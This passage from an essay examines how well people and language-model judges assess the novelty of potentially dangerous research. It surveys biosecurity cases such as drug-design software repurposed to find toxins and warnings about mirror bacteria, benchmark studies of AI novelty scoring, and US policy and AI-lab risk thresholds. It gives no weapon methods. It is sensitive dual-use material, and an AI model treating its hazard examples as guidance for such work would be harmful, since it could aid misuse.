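The idea of biological weapons was already thoroughly public when enemy warnings drew al-Qaeda's attention to it, as al-Zawahiri described in a 1999 email. Bakerlee and Alexanian note that the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had tried to build such weapons in the mid-1990s. American officials who gave public warnings had good reason to think the idea was familiar, and it was familiar to people who followed the subject. But the officials appear to have been wrong about al-Qaeda, one of the groups that mattered most.

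The evidence for this is a single message from al-Zawahiri to a colleague. He may have meant that al-Qaeda had never taken such weapons seriously, rather than that its leaders had never heard of them.

A group of specialists can overlook an idea too. In 2022 researchers at a small American company that used AI to design medicines wrote that, in decades of work on drug design, they had never thought about how their software could be misused. It normally steered away from toxic molecules, but it could also be made to look for them. They considered this after a Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats invited them to a conference on the misuse of new technology. When they tried it as a test for the conference, the software produced thousands of potentially toxic candidates in less than six hours.

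As with Graham's plough, the hard part was thinking to ask. The danger looks obvious once somebody describes it, so an outsider might well have assumed that every specialist in the field had seen it. The conference organisers had evidently been thinking along these lines already, so the idea was familiar to weapons experts but new to at least one team of drug experts. However, the researchers spoke only for themselves, and nobody surveyed the rest of the field beforehand. After widespread press coverage, the idea was clearly no longer new, and Bakerlee and Alexanian now list the case among examples that seem safe to discuss.

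The most recent case is mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that ordinary life uses. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards making mirror cells, warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade the defences of people, animals and plants. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless new evidence showed it could be safe, and published a long technical report with their reasons.

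The basic worry was public well before the 2024 warning. A 2010 article in *Wired* raised the possibility that mirror-image cells could cause a catastrophe, and scientists had discussed the subject elsewhere. But few people outside a small field had noticed, so the warning still carried an attention hazard. The group estimated that making a mirror bacterium would take at least a decade and require large investments. This counted in favour of the warning, because almost nobody could misuse it soon, while funders and scientists had time to change their plans.

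Scientists have since debated the warning at several international meetings. Many support a ban on creating mirror organisms but disagree about how much of the related chemistry it should cover. Some researchers who make mirror-image molecules think mirror organisms are too remote to justify limits on work that could lead to useful drugs.

### The errors by direction

The table sorts the cases by how estimates made at the time compare with later evidence. "Judged too new" means people thought the knowledge was less available or harder to reach than it was, and "judged too familiar" means the reverse.

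| Case | Estimate at the time | Later or outside evidence | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxin type H, 2013 | A new type that existing antitoxins can't stop | A hybrid of known types that a licensed antitoxin stops | Judged too new |
| Public-key cryptography, 1976–77 | Nobody had done it before | GCHQ had done it two to six years earlier | Judged too new |
| Mousepox, 2001 | The team thought the result unlikely | Four earlier papers described a similar effect | Probably judged too new |
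| Biological weapons, 1990s | The idea is common knowledge | Al-Qaeda's leaders had apparently overlooked it | Judged too familiar |
| Horsepox method, 2018 | Nothing new to the field | A leading specialist did not know some steps | Probably judged too familiar |
| Horsepox possibility, 2018 | Specialists already expected it | Outside analysts agreed | About right |
| Fission, 1939 | Other physicists are close | A French team published within months | About right |
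| Bird flu, 2011–12 | No published estimate | Two teams with the same funder got similar results | Cannot be scored |
| Drug design software, 2022 | No estimate; the team had not thought of it | Weapons experts were already asking | Cannot be scored |
| Mirror life, 2024 | Little noticed, and at least ten years away | None yet | Too early |

Judging knowledge too new and judging it too familiar seem to have different causes. People judged toxin H and public-key cryptography too new because they lacked information that was either in a secret archive or dependent on an experiment not yet done. Trying harder to imagine what others knew would not have helped them much. In both cases judged too familiar, experts assumed that what their own circle knew was general knowledge, as the curse of knowledge predicts.

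People who judged how close other specialists were to the same discovery, as Szilárd did, were fairly accurate. He knew who was working on the problem and what equipment they had. Someone who makes a discovery in a small field may be able to list their rivals too, but nobody can list the untrained people who might take an interest.

Several of the people who judged novelty also had a stake in the answer. Evans wanted to publish, and Lederman told NPR that without publication Tonix could not communicate with investors and partners. Arnon's claim to a major discovery depended on the toxin being new. Their claims about novelty may be honest, but someone without a stake should check them.

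### Why famous cases are a biased sample

This table can't be used to estimate error rates, because a case becomes famous only if somebody discloses the knowledge or an archive opens, and people then argue about it. If a finder correctly judges an idea to be new and stays silent, and nobody else finds it, the case stays unknown.

An example with invented numbers shows how badly this can distort the picture. Suppose finders make 1,000 decisions:

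- In 200 they judge the idea new and stay silent. They are right in 160 cases, which nobody ever hears about. In the other 40 the idea was already known, and this comes out when someone else publishes it.
- In 800 they judge the idea already known and publish it. They are right in 720 cases, which cause no controversy. In the other 80 they give the idea to dangerous people who lacked it, but evidence of this emerges in only two cases.

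In this example, finders disclosed carelessly twice as often as they kept needless secrets. But a historian would find 40 cases of needless secrecy and only two of careless disclosure, and might conclude that finders are far too cautious. With different assumptions, the historical record could be biased the other way, because a single attack would receive more attention than dozens of needless delays.

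We know about al-Zawahiri's message because a reporter in Kabul happened to buy a computer that al-Qaeda's leaders had used. Other groups may have learned something from public warnings and left no such record.

Few papers ever reach the stage of a dispute, according to figures Rappert collected. Between 2005 and 2008, the publisher of *Nature* received 74,000 submissions in biology. It identified 28 as open to misuse, about one in 2,600, and rejected none for that reason. In a sample of 16,000 manuscripts sent to the journals of the American Society for Microbiology, three received an additional security review. The Wellcome Trust, a large medical funder, flagged two grant applications between 2009 and early 2014 and turned both down on scientific grounds.

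People discussing dangerous research have therefore kept returning to the same few experiments. Rappert also found that nobody systematically records how many papers reviewers flag or what they decide. The head of the US institute that distributed much of the country's biodefence funding reportedly said that the NIH had never later judged that any research it funded had been improperly published. That would be reassuring only if somebody had consistently looked for mistakes.

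Reviewing papers one at a time also favours the conclusion that they contain nothing new. Rappert points out that most results build on earlier ones, so someone defending a paper can nearly always find a previous one that pointed in the same direction. The reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus, published in 2005, followed a long series of funded and published studies. Each step could look minor next to the one before, even if the whole series gave people a capability they had lacked.

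Much restraint happens before any formal review. In a 2007 survey of American scientists with an interest in the life sciences, nearly one in six said they had changed their research in some way because of worries about bioterrorism. Some changed what they studied, others whom they worked with or how they communicated their work. Only 16% of those contacted completed the survey, and people who worry about misuse may have been more likely to reply. But even if none of the others had changed anything, about 2.5% of everyone contacted would have done so. This is a share of people, not papers, so it can't be compared directly with the journals' figures, but it suggests that many private judgments are never recorded.

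Declassified archives are a partial remedy, because they include knowledge that people kept secret for years. But they are also biased, because governments choose what to release and seldom release secrets that still matter. GCHQ, for example, had nothing left to protect when it acknowledged its work on public-key cryptography, 20 years after outside researchers had made the same discoveries.

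## How well do reviewers and language models judge the novelty of research ideas?

The disputes over dangerous knowledge include about ten cases, several with no clear answer. Research reviewers judge thousands of harmless ideas every year, and some conferences publish their reviews, so researchers can test novelty judgments on a much larger scale. But the "right" answer in these tests is usually the reviewers' own opinion, so if reviewers disagree, even a perfect judge will seem to make mistakes.

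### How far reviewers agree

The usual measure of agreement is the correlation between two reviewers' scores, which is 1 if the scores rise and fall together exactly and 0 if they are unrelated. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) cites an average reliability of 0.34 across 48 studies of journal review and a correlation of 0.361 between two reviewers at ICLR 2023, a large machine-learning conference. In *Get detailed AI feedback on your research paper (free!)*, Jiang and Ng found a correlation of 0.41 for ICLR 2025.

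Those figures are for overall ratings, but experts seem to agree no better on novelty alone. In Si and colleagues' experiment comparing researchers' proposals with a model's, most of the 98 proposals received several novelty ratings from 1 to 10. *Navigating Ideation Space* (2026) calculates that two experts gave the same rating 19.6% of the time and came within a point 49.1% of the time. When Shen and colleagues counted ratings above 5 as "novel" and the rest as "not novel", pairs of experts agreed 57% of the time, slightly more than the 50% expected from coin tosses.

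Confident reviewers agree more with each other. At ICLR 2023, the correlation between reviewers rose from 0.24 among those who rated their confidence at 2 to 0.49 among those who rated it at 5. A disclosure review could therefore collect a confidence rating from each reviewer and give less weight to the unsure ones.

*Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) points out that low agreement between reviewers limits how well any outside system can agree with them. That limit is higher than the correlation between the reviewers. Suppose each score combines a part that all competent reviewers share with a part specific to one reviewer. If two reviewers correlate at *r*, a judge who knew the shared part exactly would correlate with either of them at √*r*. When *r* is 0.4, the limit is 0.63 against one reviewer and 0.82 against the average of three. Jiang and Ng's AI reviewer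 correlated at 0.42 with one human reviewer, so it did about as well as a second human would, but a much better judge is possible.

Comparing a model with the average of several reviewers can also make the model look better than it is, because averages contain less noise. If two reviewers correlate at 0.4, one reviewer would correlate at about 0.52 with the average of three others. On the 98 proposals, Shen and colleagues' judge correlated at 0.41 with the experts' average novelty rating. *Navigating Ideation Space* reports 0.38 for its own method, and *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) reports 0.39 for a panel of model judges. One more expert might have done better than these models, even though their results look like human-level agreement.

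Even when reviewers agree, they can be wrong, because they can share a bias. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Kevin Boudreau and colleagues had 142 researchers score 15 medical research proposals on merit rather than novelty. They measured each proposal's novelty separately, by checking which pairs of its subject keywords had never appeared together in earlier papers. The evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals, and also to proposals close to their own expertise. They may have noticed the novelty and distrusted it. Whether or not they did, a test that uses highly rated papers as its examples of novelty may leave out some of the newest ideas.

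Merit and novelty are hard to separate even when reviewers rate novelty directly. *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (Liu and Zhai, 2026) looks at ICLR papers whose reviewers agreed that the novelty was very high or very low. The conference accepted the high-novelty papers and rejected the low-novelty ones in 93.5% of cases for technical novelty and 97% for empirical novelty. One automatic measure of novelty predicted acceptance quite well, but among accepted papers alone it had no detectable relation to the reviewers' novelty ratings, so it may have been measuring quality rather than novelty.

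Researchers who build tests often leave out papers that reviewers disagreed about. In *Is this Idea Novel?*, Schopf and Färber (2026) built a test called RINoBench from 6,410 submissions to ICLR in 2022 and 2023. They kept a submission only if none of its ratings for technical and empirical novelty differed by more than one point, which removed 45% and left 3,535. Reviewers probably agreed about some of the removed submissions but found them new in only one of the two ways. Further quality checks cut the number to 1,381. The remaining ideas are easier to judge than those a disclosure reviewer will meet, because a disclosure reviewer has to judge even the ideas that experts disagree about.

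### How a novelty judge works

A novelty judge is usually an ordinary language model with written instructions. In one common format, it scores a single idea or classifies it as new or not new. In another, it picks the more novel of two ideas. Models can favour whichever idea comes first, so careful researchers test both orders. A comparison only ranks the ideas, and the more novel one may still not be new. A disclosure reviewer who used this format would therefore need to compare the dangerous idea with others whose novelty is already known.

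Without a literature search, the judge relies on what it learned in training. In Shen and colleagues' version of the search, a small model writes three queries for each idea, and a database of papers returns up to 15 results for each query. The program ranks the results by how close they are in meaning to the idea and passes the top ten to a larger model, which reads them and scores the idea's novelty. Each query reveals something about the idea to the search provider, which these studies could ignore but which is a risk when the idea is dangerous.

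Reviewers' ratings of an idea's novelty reflect both whether it has already been documented and how obvious it is, and often how important it is too. The tests described here can show whether a model judges novelty as specialists do, which is only part of what a finder needs to know. None of them measures how long other people would take to reach an idea, or whether an untrained person would think of it.

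### Good reasons and middling scores

In RINoBench, the judge reads an idea along with the titles and abstracts of about 25 related papers, taken from the references of the paper the idea came from. It then scores the idea from 1 (everything in it already exists) to 5 (highly novel) and explains the score. Schopf and Färber tested seven models, including GPT-5, o3 and DeepSeek-R1. The models' explanations included most of the points the reviewers made, but their scores were inaccurate. They mostly gave 3 or 4, and none of them gave a 1 to any idea that the reviewers had scored 1.

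The main measure is macro-F1, the average of the F1 values for each of the five scores. For a score of 2, for example, F1 combines the share of the judge's 2s that were right with the share of the real 2s that the judge found. Because all five scores count equally, a judge that never finds the 1s and 5s does badly even if those scores are rare. The best model, GPT-5, got 17.2 out of 100.

For comparison, the first three rows of the table show results for judges that don't read the ideas, calculated from the number of test ideas at each score.

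| Judge | Macro-F1 | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers 3 | 9.6 | 0.86 |
| Always answers 4 | 9.1 | 1.03 |
| Picks a score at random | 18.5 | 1.44 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9.5 | 1.04 |
| GPT-5 | 17.2 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.1 | 0.8 |

Choosing scores at random would have given a higher macro-F1 than GPT-5's, and always answering 3 would have given a smaller average error. Schopf and Färber take the small errors as a sign that the models' judgments of novelty are only somewhat inaccurate, but this is less convincing given that always answering 3 would have beaten GPT-5 on average error. The models may still have ranked the ideas in roughly the right order, which neither measure tests.

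The last two rows come from *Think-Probe-Respond*, in which Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026) gave the same test to six more models in August 2026. The best macro-F1 was 17.1, so performance on this measure had not improved. They argue that the models can judge novelty better than their scores suggest, because their explanations resemble the reviewers' but their final answers shift toward the middle of the scale.

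Their remedy replaces the model's stated score with a classifier's prediction. The model first reasons about the idea in words, without giving a number. A simple statistical classifier, trained on 1,104 ideas with known scores, then predicts the score from the model's internal state at the end of that reasoning. The researchers add the prediction to the model's text, and the model writes an explanation to fit it. On nine open models, this raised macro-F1 to between 20.0 and 25.2, about 22% better on average than the best alternative for each model.

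That is an improvement, but the score is still not far above the 18.5 expected from random answers. Part of the gain may have little to do with hidden knowledge that the model builds up by reasoning. When the researchers applied the classifier at the very start of the reasoning, the average macro-F1 across the nine models was already 20.0, compared with 22.3 at the end. The method also requires access to the model's internal state, which users of most leading commercial models don't have. They could instead record a model's scores on ideas of known novelty and adjust its later scores to match, as Brier advised for weather forecasters, but this can't help if the model ranks ideas badly.

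The similarity between the models' explanations and the reviewers' is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the models usually listed many more arguments than the reviewers did and so were likely to include the reviewers' points. *NovBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter measure on 1,684 papers from a language-technology conference. It counted a reviewer's point as covered only if the model had written something close in meaning, and no model covered more than about 27% of the points. The models judged each paper by the novelty claims in its introduction, not the full text, which probably made the task harder. Most models covered fewer points when they also received information retrieved from elsewhere. An explanation that sounds like an expert's is not enough reason for a disclosure reviewer to trust a model's score.

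### A preference for ideas written by models

Most of these ideas came from people, but people increasingly find ideas with a model's help. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 25,139 usable sets of ratings from scientists, who judged hypotheses that models had written about the puzzles in the scientists' own papers. Three model judges, one with web search, then rated the same hypotheses. No judge's scores correlated with the scientists' above 0.35 on any question.

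The judges scored almost everything in the upper middle of a nine-point scale, whereas the scientists gave weak ideas low scores. Encouraging the judges to use extreme scores barely widened their range. Two of the judges also compared the models' hypotheses with those in the original papers and rated the models' as more novel on average. DeepSeek R1's average novelty scores were 7.30 for the models' hypotheses and 6.20 for the scientists', and Gemini 2.5 Flash's were 6.67 and 4.36. The scientists did not rate their own hypotheses, so this comparison can't show that the judges were wrong.

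*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) compares expert and model judgments of novelty. Its test, RQ-Bench, contains 1,434 research questions reconstructed from 746 published computer science papers. Models read the earlier papers that had inspired each question and proposed five questions of their own. For 50 cases, two experts and two model judges compared the original question with the best of GPT-5.5's five and decided which was less obvious. The experts did not know which question came from the model.

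| Judge | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 7 | 39 | 4 |
| Expert 2 | 19 | 28 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41 | 4 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 26 | 9 | 15 |

The two experts reached the same verdict in 60% of cases, and the two model judges in 52%. An expert and a model agreed in only 22% to 40% of cases. There were only two experts, and they may have recognised some of the authors' questions, which came from well-cited papers. Still, both experts preferred the authors' questions and both models preferred GPT-5.5's, so the disagreement between experts and models is unlikely to be due to chance.

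The models' preference was stronger when they saw the questions together. When Gemini 3.1 Pro scored each question separately, it rated at least one of GPT-5.5's five questions as less obvious than the authors' question in 44.5% of cases. When it saw all six together, the figure rose to 79.3%. A finder who asks a model to compare ideas may therefore get a more decisive answer that is no more accurate.

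The experts complained that many of GPT-5.5's questions were narrow and stayed too close to one earlier paper. A comparison of the texts' meanings missed this, and even rated the authors' questions as closer to the earlier papers. But when Sinhahajari and colleagues asked Gemini directly how closely each question was tied to a single source, it rated the authors' questions as broader than any model's. A judge may therefore do better with several specific questions, such as which earlier paper comes closest and what the idea adds to it, than with one general question about novelty.

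Training on experts' ratings also helps. Bao and colleagues trained a fairly small model on scientists' preferences, and 69% of the time it picked the hypothesis that a biologist had rated more novel. The judge with web search scored 43% across all fields. For comparison, independent conference reviewers agree on which of two papers is better about 61% of the time. But no large collections of expert ratings exist for dangerous ideas, and a model trained on biologists' opinions of harmless hypotheses may not judge dangerous ones as well.

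These results suggest that a finder who reached an idea with a model's help should not rely on a similar model to judge its novelty. The model would tend to overestimate the novelty, whereas a human finder with hindsight bias would be expected to underestimate it. Nobody has measured either error for dangerous ideas, so combining a person's judgment with a model's may not cancel the errors out.

### What one sentence in the instructions can do

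*Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, October 2026) is the most thorough study of novelty judges so far. Its labels come from reviewers' comments on ICLR 2026 submissions. Claude Opus 4.6 extracted every passage in which a reviewer called the contribution new or not new. A doctoral student checked 50 of these extracts and agreed with the model on 47.

A submission counted as novel if most of its reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, and the conference accepted the paper with ratings in the top tenth of its research area. It counted as less novel if most reviewers disputed its originality, none praised it, and the conference rejected the paper with ratings in the bottom tenth. This produced 154 novel ideas and 145 less novel ones. The judges read the papers' abstracts after the researchers had removed experimental results.

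Sternlicht and colleagues also included ideas written by a model, since novelty judges often have to score those. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 only the name of a research area and asked for a new idea in a single attempt, with no access to the literature. They assumed that each of the resulting 154 ideas was less novel than the highly rated human idea it was paired with.

They tested six judges: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4. The training data of all six ended before the submission deadline. When the judges assessed human ideas one at a time, their macro-F1 ranged from about 61 to 81, compared with about 50 for guessing between the two possible answers. The next table also shows how two changes to the procedure affected results when the less novel ideas came from a model.

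| Judge | Human ideas only | Human and generated ideas | Change without a warning about trivial novelty | Change with five related abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.7 | 69.1 | +12.7 | −1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.7 | 78.4 | −8.2 | −1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.5 | 88.9 | +0.4 | +0.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 75.2 | 75.0 | −5.7 | −2.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.4 | 64.5 | +6.3 | +5.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.6 | 70.5 | +6.9 | +1.9 |

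The original instructions told the judge not to give credit for only combining familiar methods. Removing that instruction made three judges clearly better and two clearly worse. An organisation that finds good instructions for one model can't assume they will work for the next version.

The best result on human ideas was a macro-F1 of 80.5, which means that about four verdicts in five were right. A judge that accurate could still be wrong about most of the ideas it calls new, if few of the ideas it sees are new. Suppose worried finders bring forward 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are new, and the judge correctly identifies 80% of the new ideas and 80% of the old ones. It will label 80 new ideas and 180 old ones as new, so only 31% of the ideas with that label will be new. When it calls an idea old, it will be right 97% of the time, but it will miss 20 new ideas. Its accuracy on real cases would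 probably be lower, because the test used only ideas from the extremes.

Changing the instructions had the largest effect when the judge compared a human idea with a generated one. One version said that reviewers at a top AI conference had found one of the two ideas novel and the other not, and asked which was which. Another asked which idea was novel without mentioning reviewers. GPT-5.4's accuracy was 52.6 percentage points lower without the mention of reviewers, falling below 50%, and its verdict changed on 55.8% of the pairs. On pairs of human ideas, the same change shifted GPT-5.4's accuracy by only about 7 points, so testing it on human ideas alone would have made it look fairly stable. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy shifted by 21 points on those pairs.

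One possible explanation is that the sentence about reviewers led judges to guess which text was a real paper, since only the human ideas had been submitted to a conference. Sternlicht and colleagues partly tested this by rewriting all the ideas in the same format, and the large shifts remained. The rewriting removed differences in style, but a judge might still have recognised a real paper by how fully its idea was worked out.

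The study's main weakness is its assumption about the generated ideas. A simple request to a model could occasionally produce an idea as new as a good conference paper, and a judge that rated it that way would be marked wrong. Sternlicht and colleagues reply that this could affect the measured accuracy but not the finding that judgments are unstable. If a judge gives opposite answers about the same pair, at least one answer is wrong, whatever the true label is.

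They also asked a computer science professor to compare 30 pairs without knowing which ideas came from a model. They chose 25 of these because Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest judge at such comparisons, had got them wrong. The professor preferred the human idea every time and considered none of the generated ideas novel. If the labels had been wrong for 10% of such pairs, this result would have had only about a 4% chance of occurring. However, it is one person's opinion, in a field where experts often disagree.

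Sternlicht and colleagues criticise earlier tests for treating acceptance as a sign of novelty, but their own labels for human ideas also relied on acceptance and high ratings, in addition to the reviewers' comments. Given what Liu and Zhai found, some of the judges' success may come from recognising good papers. This matters for dangerous ideas because a crude, badly described idea can still be new.

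Averaging can hide unreliable judgments of individual ideas. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* compared two kinds of model judge on 2,708 ideas and found a correlation of 0.35 between their scores for single ideas. The correlation was 0.79 between their average scores for 14 groups of ideas. Such averages may help a developer tell which of two systems produces newer ideas, although Sternlicht and colleagues found that changing the instructions could shift even that kind of comparison by up to 29 points. Averaging doesn't help with a disclosure decision, which concerns a single idea.

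### Does searching the literature help?

In most of Sternlicht and colleagues' tests, giving the judge five related abstracts made little difference, although a judge that can look up earlier work should do better than one that relies on memory. The largest statistically significant gain was 16 points, and only some models gained at all. Reducing the time a model spent reasoning lowered its score by at most 7 points, and GPT-5.4 got 6 points better at assessing single ideas when it reasoned less.

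They then built a much stronger judge from GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, which could search the web without limit and reason for longer. It reached a macro-F1 of 78 on the human and generated ideas. Claude Opus 4.6 with five abstracts scored 11 points higher at a tenth of the cost. Two specialised systems for checking novelty scored 8 to 29 points below the cheapest ordinary judge.

The researchers read ten cases in which papers retrieved by search had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. In one, reviewers had found the idea's combination of two concepts original. The judge gave the same verdict until it was shown separate papers on each concept, then dismissed the idea as "a direct combination of existing ingredients". This resembles hindsight bias in patent examination. In another case, the judge had correctly classed a generated idea as a loose assembly of known parts, but called it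 novel after the search returned nothing that matched the whole.

The second mistake is more worrying for known dangerous ideas, because a search that fails to find an earlier paper can be mistaken for proof that none exists. These tests also provide little evidence of how often that happens. RINoBench supplies the related papers, so it tests whether a judge can compare an idea with earlier work but not whether the judge can find that work.

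Earlier work on an idea is hard to find when it uses different words. In *All That Glitters Is Not Novel* (2025), Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 AI-written research proposals. The experts judged that 24% of the proposals either paraphrased an existing paper's method step by step or borrowed heavily from one. The researchers who wrote the earlier papers confirmed the matches. None of the copied proposals credited its source, and automatic plagiarism detectors were poor at catching them.

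These experts knew they were looking for copies. A reviewer who is only asked how novel a proposal seems may never look for them, which may be one reason model-written ideas get high novelty ratings. A disclosure reviewer could assign one person to assume the idea is old and spend a fixed number of hours trying to prove that it is.

Mathematics offers a clearer test because specialists can check whether an old proof settles a problem. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists problems posed by Paul Erdős and marks which are still open. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom replied that the model had found existing papers he did not know about, and that "open" on his site meant only that he was unaware of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature well, but people mistook the results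 for new discoveries.

In early 2026, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* reported a larger attempt by a team led by Google DeepMind researchers. The team applied an AI system to 700 problems marked as open on Bloom's site and settled 13. Five of the solutions appeared to be new, and the literature already contained answers to the other eight problems. The researchers concluded that these problems had stayed on the list because they were obscure rather than hard. They also warned that a model may reproduce a proof from its training data without identifying it as someone else's.

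Among the problems that this system settled, the label "open" was wrong for eight of 13, even though a specialist maintained the list and other mathematicians could correct it. The share would be lower for famous problems, which more people follow. A finder's impression that nobody has published an idea usually rests on much less checking than this list received. The episodes also show that models can be useful for finding papers that an expert has missed. A person can read and verify a paper that a model finds, so the paper is far better evidence than the model's opinion that an idea is new.

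### Newer models

Most of the AI judges in these studies date from 2025 or early 2026. The newest are GPT-5.6 Sol, in Sternlicht and colleagues' search experiment, and two smaller models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, in *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026). That study checked its judges against three doctoral students' ratings of 20 ideas, a sample too small to show much. None of the studies tested a model from the Claude Fable 5, GPT-6 or Gemini 4 families.

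The results so far give little reason to assume that newer models judge novelty better. On human ideas, Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 10 points higher than Opus 4.5, while GPT-5.4 scored about 9 points lower than GPT-5.1. The newest models were probably trained on more papers and can search more thoroughly, so they may well miss less earlier work. But they might still give middling scores, prefer ideas written by models or change their verdicts when someone rewords the question.

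## How is novelty weighed in today's reviews of dangerous knowledge, and what part do models play?

In 2007 and again in 2024, American guidance on dangerous biological research instructed reviewers to consider whether the information was new, but the federal policy that took over in July 2026 does not include that instruction.

### Government rules

The 2007 questions come from *Responsible Communication of Life Sciences Research with Dual Use Potential*, a report by the NSABB, the advisory board that later reviewed the two bird flu papers. "Dual-use" research has peaceful aims but could also help someone cause harm. The board wanted researchers, institutions and journals to ask "Is the information novel?" and, before communicating a result, "To what extent is it novel?" It did not define "novel" or specify to whom the information might be new. It suggested checking whether someone would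 have to combine the information with other knowledge to cause harm, and whether that knowledge was already available.

The U.S. Government's 2024 *US DURC PEPP Implementation Guidance* was more specific. Under it, committees at research institutions considered whether anyone had already described similar results, where and in how much detail, and how easily others could get them. Both new information and known information combined in a new way raised concern. The concern about combining known information fits the horsepox dispute, in which one objection was that the paper put all the steps in one place.

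These questions cover whether an idea is already documented and how easy the record is to access, but not how obvious the idea was or how soon someone else would have had it. Under the guidance, committees were also expected to express some judgments in words such as "highly likely" rather than as percentages. Calculating a Brier score from such answers would require agreement on what probability each phrase means, so even a complete archive of these reviews would reveal little about the committees' calibration.

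*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced the 2024 rules. It bars federal funding for experiments that aim at, or carry a substantial risk of, any of seven outcomes, if serious harm to society could follow. These outcomes include making a pathogen spread more easily and bringing back an extinct one. The ban also covers creating mirror organisms. If an experiment only might have such an outcome, an independent national body must review it before an agency can fund it.

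The ban applies equally to new experiments and to repeats of published ones. This is sensible for preventing accidents, because an escaped virus is no less dangerous for being well known. It works less well for information. The policy counts information hazards among the possible harms but gives no advice on how to assess them. Reviewers will still have to consider novelty, but without an agreed standard. Government departments have until mid-January 2027 to publish their own guidance, which could supply one.

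The policy does require a different kind of forecast, about an experiment's outcome. An experiment has the potential for a dangerous outcome if experts would expect that outcome "with a non-trivial likelihood". Outcomes they think possible but highly unlikely do not count. The Australian mousepox team thought its result unlikely, and a reviewer who thought it slightly less likely could have let the experiment through. Surprising results are often the newest, and a review that relies on experts' expectations will tend to miss them. Researchers who find that their work may meet the definition of the banned research must stop at once and report it within 24 hours, but by then the dangerous knowledge may already exist.

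The ban doesn't cover purely computational work, even if it produces designs for new biological agents, unless the work involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will instead convene a group to monitor developments where biology and AI meet. A design can be an information hazard even if nobody has built it and it can't escape from a laboratory, and it may be more novel than anything in the literature.

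### Journals and research groups

Journals have more freedom than laboratories. Under the 2026 policy, they "should consider" setting up review procedures for potentially dangerous work, and authors must describe their precautions in a cover letter only if the journal asks. Journals also normally treat novelty as a reason to publish, so one referee can favor a paper because its result is new while another opposes it for the same reason. The NSABB noted in 2007 that most journals cannot realistically limit a paper to selected readers, a problem it later faced with the bird flu papers.

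The biosecurity centre at RAND has a more detailed procedure. According to Atanda and colleagues, a project leader first fills in a form stating whether the work is likely to reveal an unknown type of information hazard, create a new example of a known type, or amplify an existing hazard. The last option can cover attention hazards, where the knowledge isn't new. This form usually takes less than half an hour, and a later, more detailed one takes about an hour. A particularly novel hazard is one reason for the centre's leaders to call in its review board.

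The result depends mainly on a grid with five levels of likelihood and five of impact. The grid does not score novelty, so novelty matters only if it changes one of those two scores or if the leadership considers it separately. Atanda and colleagues warn that the lowest likelihood level can include both a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance, which for an event that would kill a million people means anywhere from 100 to 10,000 expected deaths. They recommend calculating the expected harm directly in such cases. An estimate of lead time would fit into that calculation much more easily than into the grid.

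When project leaders repeat the assessment at the end of a project, reviewers compare the answers with the earlier ones. The comparison could show how estimates change as people learn more, but not whether the estimates were right. Leaders can copy their earlier answers, which saves time but makes a fresh judgment less likely.

Less formal groups leave more to individual judgment. *How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?* reports that even senior specialists have different thresholds for what counts as an information hazard. It proposes a manual, and a hotline that newcomers could use to ask a trusted person whether something is safe to discuss. In the comments, its author pointed out that Bakerlee and Alexanian's guidance does not cover what is safe to tell a language model. So anyone who wants to ask a model whether an idea is new must first decide whether asking is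 safe, with little guidance.

### Novelty in OpenAI's risk thresholds

AI companies have to make a related judgment when they decide whether a model is safe to release. OpenAI uses two thresholds, quoted in *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). A model with High capability could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", and one with Critical capability could introduce "unprecedented new pathways". Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a Critical model needs safeguards even during development.

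Help with a new threat therefore triggers stricter rules than help with a known one. This is reasonable if defenders are less prepared for threats nobody has seen before, but it doesn't mean help with old ideas is safer. In the earlier example of 1,000 untrained people who want to do harm, an idea familiar to every specialist was still new to 980 of them. A model that explained it to all of them would only amplify an existing pathway, yet it could do more harm than a model that gave a few experts something original.

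Telling new pathways from existing ones also requires knowledge that may be secret. In 1976 an outside evaluator would have called public-key cryptography unprecedented, although GCHQ had secretly worked it out years before. Weapons programmes keep secrets too, so a company may need a government's help to find out whether a pathway is new.

The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists five conditions for a danger to count in OpenAI's framework: it must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Taken literally, the novelty condition would exclude any model that only amplifies an existing pathway. The two definitions are compatible if a danger also counts as novel when more people become able to use a known method.

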